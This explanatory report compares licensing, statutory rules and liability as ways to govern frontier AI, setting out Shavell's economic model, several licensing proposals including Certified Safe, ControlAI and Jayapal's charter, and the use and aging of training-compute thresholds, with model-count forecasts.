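# Licensing frontier AI development, compared with statutory rules and liability

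## What are the three legal ways to protect people from a dangerous product?

Under a licensing system for frontier AI, a company would need permission from a public authority before training or releasing a highly capable AI model. The authority could attach conditions and later revoke the permission. Governments already require permission for many hazardous activities, such as running a nuclear power station or selling a new medicine. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, considers licenses for deploying frontier models, and potentially for developing them, as one way to make companies meet safety standards.

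The law has two other ways to get a company to take care. A legislature can write a rule that binds everyone who makes the product and punish whoever breaks it. Or the law can leave the maker free to act and let people sue if the product hurts them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) includes all three approaches among the legal system's options for AI, but they apply to other products too, and an ordinary product shows the differences more clearly.

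### One medicine, three routes

Suppose a company makes a new blood-pressure pill that damages the liver in a small share of patients.

A statutory rule is a duty that legislation places on everyone it covers, without requiring them to get permission first. Here it might require every box to carry a warning about the liver. The legislature, or an agency acting under its authority, writes the rule once for all manufacturers. An inspector who finds a box without the warning can act even if no patient has fallen ill, but the agency has to prove the breach.

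Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It comes mainly from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. If a patient whose liver was damaged sues the company that made her pill for negligence, she must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. In most US civil cases, she must show that this is more likely than not. Some activities carry strict liability, under which the company must pay even if it took all due care, but the patient must still show that the pill caused her injury.

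A license is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority that grants it usually attaches conditions. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer must use clinical trial results to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. If the evidence is too weak, the agency refuses approval. An authority can also later suspend a license, which withdraws it temporarily, or revoke it permanently.

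| | Rule on the label | Suit by the patient | Approval before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Legislature or agency writes the rule; inspectors enforce it | The patient sues; a court decides | The manufacturer applies; the agency decides |
| When | Duty runs from the first sale; enforcement follows a breach | After an injury | Before the first sale |
| On what information | General knowledge of the risk; inspection of the box | The facts of one injury, including company records | Trial data from the applicant |
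| Who must prove the case | The agency | The patient | The manufacturer |
| Sanction | Fine, seizure or prosecution | Damages | Refusal, suspension or revocation; penalties for selling without approval |

Lawyers and economists call control before harm occurs *ex ante* and control after it *ex post*. Licensing is ex ante and liability is ex post, although the prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. Statutory rules can be either. The warning label is an ex ante duty, since it applies before anyone falls ill. Many general consumer-protection statutes prohibit unfair or deceptive conduct in broad terms without imposing any ex ante duty. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera point out in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (2025) that such laws do not require a company to audit its algorithms or assess their impact, so they may not be enforced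 until somebody has been harmed. Newer AI statutes add upfront duties for that reason. One of the paper's examples is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish details of their training data.

The timing also changes what the decision-maker can know. A drug agency has to predict harm before the drug is sold. A trial with a few thousand participants can easily miss an injury that strikes one patient in fifty thousand, and the agency will then approve a pill it would have refused with better evidence. A court has the benefit of hindsight, but it rules too late to prevent the injury to the patient who sued.

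Rules and licenses also differ in what happens when the agency is slow, which matters a great deal in a fast-moving industry. A pill can go on sale before the agency has written or enforced a labeling rule, leaving the public without that protection. Under licensing, the pill stays off the market until the agency decides, so delay hurts the manufacturer and the patients who would have benefited.

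### Registration, certification and bans

Registration is one of several arrangements that look like licensing but have quite different effects. The company must tell the authority what it is making, and perhaps report some facts about it, but the authority has no power to refuse. Anderljung and colleagues propose registration and reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and they treat the enforcement of safety standards as a separate matter. A registration law that adds a waiting period and lets the authority object during it is in effect a licensing law.

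Certification is optional approval by an expert body that has examined the product. Buyers or insurers may insist on a certificate, but selling without one is still legal. Anderljung and colleagues count voluntary certification as self-regulation and doubt that it would be enough without government intervention.

Under a ban, nobody can get permission. In practice, a ban can differ little from licensing, because a licensing authority may never grant a license and a ban may allow case-by-case exemptions.

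The word "license" also has a private meaning, which causes confusion in AI. When a developer publishes a model "under a license", the license is a set of terms on which users may copy and use it. The developer sets these terms for its users, and they involve no permission from the state.

### How the routes combine

A country can use more than one of these routes at once. Licensing requires a statute (or some other legal authority) that creates the licensing body, makes the unlicensed activity unlawful and sets the penalties. The conditions of a license then bind the company that holds it much as a statutory rule would.

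Statutory rules also affect lawsuits. If a company violates a statute designed to prevent the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. Courts typically regard compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. The maker of the blood-pressure pill could print the required warning and still lose to a patient who shows that a careful company would have done more.

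US environmental law has many such combinations. In *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, Abelkop (2014) gives the example of a noisy factory. Zoning rules keep most factories away from houses, and a neighbor can still sue for nuisance when the zoning fails. For toxic waste, one federal statute governs handling from production to disposal, while another makes the responsible parties liable for harm from exposure after it occurs. Abelkop concludes that tort law seldom works well as the only instrument but is useful alongside regulation. He also warns that evidence on how far liability reduces harm to health and the environment is scarce and hard to produce. Much of the argument about the right mix therefore rests on theory.

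### Shavell's four variables

Discussions of the theory most often begin with Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, asks when society should control a risk through liability and when through safety regulation. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether that party might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

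A companion paper shows how the first three work. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company spends an amount *x* on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, and an accident would cause harm *h*. The best outcome for society is the level of care that makes the total of precaution and expected harm as small as possible:

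*x + p(x)h*

A company that faces only liability does a different sum. Let *q* be the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* the company's assets. The company then minimizes

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because nobody can collect more than the company has. If a suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two expressions are the same, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. If *q* falls below one, or *y* below *h*, the company spends too little.

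The case for regulation is therefore stronger when a company cannot pay the full damages, because the threat of them does not fully deter it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The case is also stronger when a company has a good chance of escaping suit. Shavell is referring to harm that is hard to trace to its source or that is spread thinly over many victims, and he singles out risks to health and the environment. The liver damage from the pill is hard to trace, since a patient may blame age or drink and never suspect the medicine.

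Companies usually know their own products better than officials do, which favors liability. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how such harms vary across the industry. The regulator can therefore do no better than set a single standard that suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then take more care than they should, and more dangerous ones take too little. Liability avoids this by letting each company decide how much care to take based on what it knows about its own risk. But regulation can do better when the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not, perhaps because nobody in the industry has studied it. Shavell extends the model to this case. Companies that underestimate the danger will take too little care however large the damages they face, and a regulatory standard can correct the mistake.

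Liability also generally costs less to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains why with an example about restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of damage, so sprinklers reduce expected harm from $4,000 to $1,000 and are worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500. An inspector spends that on every restaurant, while a court checks only after a fire. Only 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have a fire, so the expected cost of checking through the courts is $5 per restaurant. The owner still installs sprinklers, because $2,000 is less than the $4,000 he would otherwise expect to pay in damages.

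Random inspections reduce the cost of regulation, but in the model they never remove liability's advantage. This result depends on the generous assumptions that the restaurant can pay, victims always sue after a fire, and courts and inspectors make no mistakes. Shavell accepts that regulation may be preferable when companies cannot be made to pay damages or when causation is hard to prove. He also notes that an accident can destroy the evidence of whether anyone took the precaution.

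The four variables seldom all favor the same method, and in the formal model the best policy is often to use both regulation and liability. If damages still give companies a reasonable incentive to take care, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, since the fear of suits will push the more dangerous companies above it. If that incentive is very weak, adding liability to regulation brings no benefit. If companies can always pay and victims always sue, liability works better alone. Shavell thinks that actual legal systems broadly follow this logic, because the typical tort, in a field with little regulation, has the features that suit liability, while serious hazards to health or the environment have those that call for regulation.

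His comparison does not distinguish licenses from statutory rules, because "regulation" in these papers covers both. In the 1983 model, a company must meet the standard before engaging in the activity, which describes a license fairly well. In the sprinkler example, an inspector fines restaurants for noncompliance, which is how a statutory rule works. A legislature can therefore use the four variables to determine that lawsuits are not enough for some hazard, but not to decide whether to require permission in advance. That decision depends mainly on how bad it would be to discover a breach only after the activity has begun, and on how much society loses while applicants wait.

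### The AI terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Anderljung and colleagues instead define it by its danger, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they recommend come before anyone knows what a model can do, and they admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. The first definition is easier to apply, though it also covers a leading model that turns out to be harmless. Both definitions leave out narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, even if they are dangerous.

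Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as one addition or one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days. FLOP here means a total number of operations, not operations per second, which measure a chip's speed. Training compute matters to licensing because it is the usual test for which models need permission.

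A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it responds, and training adjusts them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or programming interface.

Developing a model means training, refining and testing it. Deploying it means making it available to people outside the company through a chatbot, a programming interface or open weights. Internal use falls between the two. The company runs the model for its own purposes, such as writing software or doing research, but doesn't offer it to anyone else.

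Approval before sale comes early enough for a medicine, because it harms no patients while it stays in the laboratory. An AI model may cause harm before it is released. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a new model by asking it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Because the company has not yet deployed the model, a license that applied only to release would not have covered the test.

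## How would a license to develop frontier AI work?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (PBS, *Watch live*, 2023).

Senator Lindsey Graham took up the proposal at the same hearing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he named statutory schemes, the legal system and agencies as three tested ways to protect consumers from a product. He thought AI had no statutory scheme and compared it with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He suggested an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. Christina Montgomery, who testified for IBM, did not want a new agency. She preferred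 to build on existing regulation and accepted only that some AI tools might need a license.

The idea of licensing AI predates Altman's testimony. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that designs a licensing process for frontier AI step by step, cites Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article *An FDA for Algorithms*. It also quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who asked a different Senate committee for a licensing regime a month before Altman testified. Altman was describing OpenAI's position in 2023, when GPT-4 was its leading model, and his testimony does not commit the company today.

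That September Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, published a framework for legislation, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would need a license from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. They would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants. Alongside licensing, the framework would let victims sue.

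The framework would have required companies to register and to maintain those programs, but it did not specify whether they needed a license before training a model or only before releasing it. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress has not since enacted a licensing law for frontier models.

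### The cluster, the training run and the release

A government could require a license at three points. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) illustrates them with OpenAI and Microsoft, using the example of ChatGPT, which was trained on computing hardware that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft would need its data centers licensed for training frontier models. OpenAI would need a development license to train a model in one of those centers, and then a deployment license to offer the finished model to customers.

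The data-center license comes earliest. A cluster of thousands of specialized chips is expensive and hard to hide, and the regulator can inspect its security before the cluster holds any model worth stealing. But the owner may know little about what a customer is training there, so the regulator learns almost nothing from this license about how dangerous the model will be.

A development license deals with harm that can happen before release, such as a model escaping during testing or being stolen. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a newly trained model from a badly protected cluster. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers often try out a model on their own staff and on paid testers before launching it. Some models may never go on sale, because the company uses them to make other products it sells. A deployment license would not cover any of these cases. But a development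 license has the weakness that the regulator must rely on forecasts, because it has to decide before the model exists.

With a deployment license, the regulator can examine a finished model, much as a drug agency examines a finished drug. Smith mentions a variant in which the government licenses only deployment but refuses a license if the developer trained the model carelessly. This gives developers a reason to behave well from the start, but it doesn't stop someone who has already stolen a copy of the model from using it.

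Licenses to deploy a technology are more familiar than licenses to develop one, but Anderljung and colleagues cite US precedents for controlling development too. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who keep certain dangerous germs or toxins must register, undergo security checks and allow inspections. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI, where other regulation looks inadequate, and in 2023 they thought it might be excessive for then-current models.

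### One model under "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission both before training and before release. The process follows the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of airplane. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run it in five phases, and the developer would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and offer it to the public as a chatbot. In the first phase, Ideation, Larkfield talks informally with the agency about the design and how it might eventually demonstrate that the model is safe. It only has to file a report of the training compute it plans to use. Because that amount is above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Larkfield stays in the licensing process. A company planning a model below the threshold would normally leave the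 process at this point, although the agency could keep it in if the model was just under the threshold or had an unusual design.

Most of the paperwork comes in the second phase, Before Training. The agency appoints a board of its own senior officials and independent machine-learning experts, and Larkfield applies to them for authorization to train. The application has five parts:

- the model's architecture, its training data and the way Larkfield intends to release it
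- a timetable for each stage of training, with the exact number of operations
- a forecast of what the model will be able to do at various checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model that testers can examine
- the safety measures for the training run, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected
- evidence that the data center, and every other place where Larkfield will store or use the model, is secure enough

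The forecast has no real counterpart in drug or aircraft approval. Developers can make one because a model's performance improves fairly regularly with compute and data, a pattern known as scaling laws, though new abilities that appear suddenly are harder to predict. Larkfield might predict that its model will solve 40% to 50% of a set of hacking exercises halfway through training. The board checks the reasoning and uses the forecast to decide how much security the run needs. Larkfield pays for unnecessary security if its forecast is too high and risks an interruption later if it is too low.

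The third phase, training, can begin once the board authorizes it. Suppose the model solves 70% of the exercises at the halfway checkpoint. Larkfield must then revise its forecast for the rest of the run, and if the new forecast is much higher, it must also strengthen its security. In an extreme case, the board can order a pause. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world only a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly. The board can also stop the run if it would probably have refused to authorize it had it seen the new forecast at the outset.

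While the model trains, Larkfield and the agency write two documents. The agency does most of the work on the first, which lists the requirements the model must meet before release. Larkfield does most of the work on the second, which describes an experiment for each requirement. Drug and aircraft regulators do much of this planning as a separate stage, but a training run lasts several months, so planning during the run saves time.

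Aviation shows how specific the requirements can be. An airplane's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add extra requirements for new designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. An AI requirement might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a named test. If the checkpoints showed that Larkfield's model could browse the internet by itself, the agency might also require the model to follow the instructions websites publish for automated visitors.

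In the fourth phase, Compliance Showing and Finding, Larkfield runs the experiments and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The testers must try to bring out the model's worst behavior, using any method available to its eventual users. The agency has full access to the model, observes some of the experiments and repeats others, preferably without telling Larkfield in advance which ones. If the evidence that the model meets a requirement is weak, the board can ask for more. If the model fails, Larkfield can alter it and repeat many of the tests, or propose a narrower release to which that requirement does not apply, such as offering the model only to a few business customers instead of to everyone.

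If the board is satisfied, it issues a document that specifies how Larkfield may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The final phase, Post-Deployment, lasts as long as the model is in use. The approval has no fixed expiry date, but Larkfield must retest the model as people find new ways to improve its performance. Larkfield must also report harmful incidents, admit inspectors and notify the agency before retraining the model to fix a safety problem. The agency can respond to violations by fining Larkfield or by suspending or revoking the approval.

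The procedure is much clearer than the safety requirements. *Certified Safe* doesn't list the requirements, and it counts writing a complete list, and proving that a model satisfies it, among the most serious unsolved problems. The FAA's list comes from decades of experience with aircraft and their accidents. Nobody has comparable experience of large-scale harm from AI, so a regulator could cover every danger it knew about and still miss the most important one. *Certified Safe* suggests starting mostly with broad principles and adding more precise rules as the regulator learns. This is sensible, but it would give the board a great deal of discretion and leave the first applicants guessing at what it would accept.

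### Licensing the computers, the uses or the company

Other designs license different things. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes three licenses. A developer would need a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the *Certified Safe* threshold, and would have to explain how it would manage the risks and shut the system down if they became unacceptable. Cloud companies and data centers operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A company that built a product on a licensed model would need an application license for the product's declared purpose and economic sector. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed.

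The compute license would cover even small clusters. About a hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would exceed the limit, yet they would need more than three years to carry out 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required owners to report only clusters a thousand times faster than the limit. The low limit makes more sense as a precaution against developers who divide a training run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of it.

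ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, even in models too small to need a license. It would prohibit AI systems from surpassing human intelligence at general tasks, escaping the environment their operators had set for them, or improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would stop a developer from using its current model to write software for training the next one.

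Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would license the company itself. Her National AI Charter Act, released on October 1, 2026, would bar AI companies from operating in the United States without a public charter. The proposal is a legislative framework that has not been introduced as a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026), although Jayapal and Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* both called it one.

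Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the charters of smaller companies. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years, a long time in this industry, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old when Jayapal published the framework. A company with a high-risk system would also have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval before releasing it. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

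Jayapal's proposal is modeled on the national bank charter, but an agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, grants those charters. If Congress decided on the largest AI companies, the most consequential applications would go to politicians, who have no laboratory for testing AI systems and don't have to give reasons for their votes.

Many of the charter's terms concern market power and workers more than safety. Company boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and no company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Jayapal confirmed in December that Amazon Web Services would have to give up one or the other (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). The framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell how many businesses would need a charter.

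| Design | What needs permission | Who is covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment, and possibly development | Developers of models that could severely endanger the public | Left open |
| *Certified Safe* | Each model, before training and again before release | Developers planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP | A federal AI agency |
| ControlAI | Training runs, large computing facilities and applications | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, facilities above 10^17 FLOP per second, and companies building on licensed models | An independent commission |
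| Jayapal's charter | The company, and each high-risk system before release | Every "AI company", a term still undefined | Congress for the largest companies, a new authority for the rest |

Compute thresholds have their own problems, but they at least let a developer work out before it starts whether it needs permission. A developer cannot work that out in advance from a test based on danger, such as the one Anderljung and colleagues use.

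### What the license holder has to do

The proposals agree more on the conditions a license should impose. Security is usually one of them, because someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without meeting any of the other conditions. Smith would require secure buildings and hardware, limits on who can access the model, and programs to detect disloyal employees. *Certified Safe* suggests grading data centers by the strongest attacker they could keep out. A data center that could stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service could host only less capable models.

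Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Smith wants them at regular intervals during training, before release, and throughout the model's use. In January 2024, he considered the science of evaluation very young, and even leading developers were discovering safety problems after release. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but when it finds none, the testers may just not have asked in the right way. The reliability of a license that depends on evaluations is therefore limited by how well testers can draw out dangerous behavior.

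Monitoring is meant to catch what the evaluations missed. The developer checks users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. This works if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but if the weights are open, the developer can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. A regulator that required monitoring would in effect refuse permission for open-weight models. To permit one, it would have to be confident before release that the model was safe without monitoring.

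License holders would also have to report incidents. *Certified Safe* proposes including near misses and collecting the reports in a central database, as the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration already do in their fields. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted a public database. The reports would alert the regulator to faulty models and gradually give it the accident record it needs to write better requirements for later applicants.

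### Who would run it

Smith found no obvious place for a licensing body in the US government. The Department of Commerce had experience with export controls on advanced chips and had just created an AI Safety Institute to test models. The Department of Energy had national laboratories, supercomputers, and experience handling nuclear secrets, which would help in testing whether a model could reveal them. *Certified Safe* places its imaginary agency in Energy but says the process would work equally well elsewhere. The third option was a new agency or commission. ControlAI would move the institute out of Commerce and put it under commissioners with staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority of seats.

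The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is far from a licensing authority. In June 2026 it still had no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill would provide that authorization and $100 million a year for three years, but the center would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, not issue licenses. The sponsors later divided the draft into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

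Wherever the regulator was housed, it would need people who could tell a sound experiment from a misleading one. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The US government has trouble recruiting comparable experts in AI. According to *Certified Safe*, about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9% of all people with doctorates. In a 2020 survey that the paper cites, people with AI doctorates ranked government below universities and industry for career growth, colleagues and the freedom to pursue their own research.

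*Certified Safe* argues that the shortage need not be fatal. Few companies can afford to train a model above the threshold, so the agency would have few applications to consider at once. It could hire academics for particular cases and would build up a private collection of tests over time. The agency could also pass much of the testing to developers that have earned its trust. This would reduce the number of staff it needs but make it more dependent on the companies it is supposed to check.

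The regulator would need its own computing power and salaries high enough to attract specialists, and fees from applicants could pay for some of this. Fees provided slightly more than half of the $4.6 billion that the Food and Drug Administration budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024. An AI agency would need much less, since the FDA oversees tens of thousands of products and facilities. But an agency that depends on fees from a handful of companies has a reason to keep them happy. Blumenthal and Hawley's strict conflict-of-interest rules for staff would help with officials who hope to work for those companies later, but not with the agency's dependence on fees.

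Smith suspects that speed may matter most in enforcing AI rules, because the technology changes so quickly. Drug regulation shows how hard it is to set the right deadline. A 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects. An AI licensing law would also need a deadline, and a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. If the application is then approved automatically, an understaffed agency will let through models it has not properly examined. If the developer has to keep waiting, the same agency can block a safe model by failing to decide.

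## Is training compute a good test of who needs a license?

A licensing agency's workload depends on how many models need permission. *Certified Safe* and ControlAI's proposal both determine this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP in *Certified Safe* and 10^25 FLOP in ControlAI's proposal.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that no other measure currently works as well as training compute for deciding who needs a license. A developer can estimate its compute before training, and more compute tends to make a model more capable, and so more useful to everyone, including criminals. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The cloud company that supplied the chips can confirm the total without learning the developer's secrets.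 Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, make much the same case. Both papers propose using the threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and both expect regulators to update it.

### Counting the operations

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

*C = 6ND*

*C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs

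6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a real model of about this size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, estimates that it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100, an older AI chip, does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training the model in the example would take 10,000 A100s about 19 weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed.

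For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few sections of the model, *N* counts only the parameters in use. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it would take only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The original example falls between the two best-known thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26, the same figure as President Biden's revoked executive order. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that neither EU nor US regulators explained why they chose their figures.

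Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several and finds that thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, while thresholds for bans range from 10^24 to 10^27. One proposal would ban models that fall below the licensing or monitoring thresholds in two others.

### How many models would need a license?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They first project the world's total compute use for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year in their central case. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of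 the year's largest used about 90% of training compute. They run the simulation 1,000 times, varying uncertain quantities such as the largest model's share of the total.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of the year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
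|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's published list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. That roughly fits the forecast medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, but Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold. It gives figures above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and calls the Claude estimate speculative. The list is too old to test the forecasts for 2026.

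Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It projects more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but the two forecasts are not fully independent because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. Many developers no longer disclose their training compute, so Epoch often has to infer it from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

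For a licensing agency, the number of new applications each year matters more than the total number of models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. That could strain the process in *Certified Safe*, which depends on receiving few applications at a time. The forecasts also exclude models that companies never release, which a development license would cover. Some of the released models will come from developers outside the agency's jurisdiction, which reduces its load. Even so, an agency that could handle a 10^26 FLOP threshold in its first year might not be able to in its third.

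### How a fixed line ages

A fixed compute threshold gradually covers models that are no longer at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a dangerous ability that once required a training run above the threshold may later need only a run below it.

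If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in *t* years, where

*t = log 10 / log r*

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP will need 10^25 after about 2.1 years, or after about 1.3 years if the fall is sixfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at the slower rate, a model that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. The price of computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so the cost of reaching a capability falls faster than the compute it needs.

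The figure of 3x comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated 2.83x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure by a different method. They combined the results of 38 standard tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that the score depends on training compute *F* as follows:

*capability = k log F + b*

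Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average *k* across the three families was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

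The estimates are highly uncertain, ranging from 1x to 50x a year across the three families. At 1x, the compute threshold would not become outdated, while at 50x, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in seven months. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best training methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. They distrust the highest figures, which come from the Llama 3.1 family, but found no strong reason to leave them out.

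*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that algorithms improve at a steady annual rate. Its extrapolations suggest that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both bring larger gains in larger training runs. If that is right, a developer with little compute benefits less than the average rate implies, and models trained below the licensing threshold will take longer to gain dangerous abilities.

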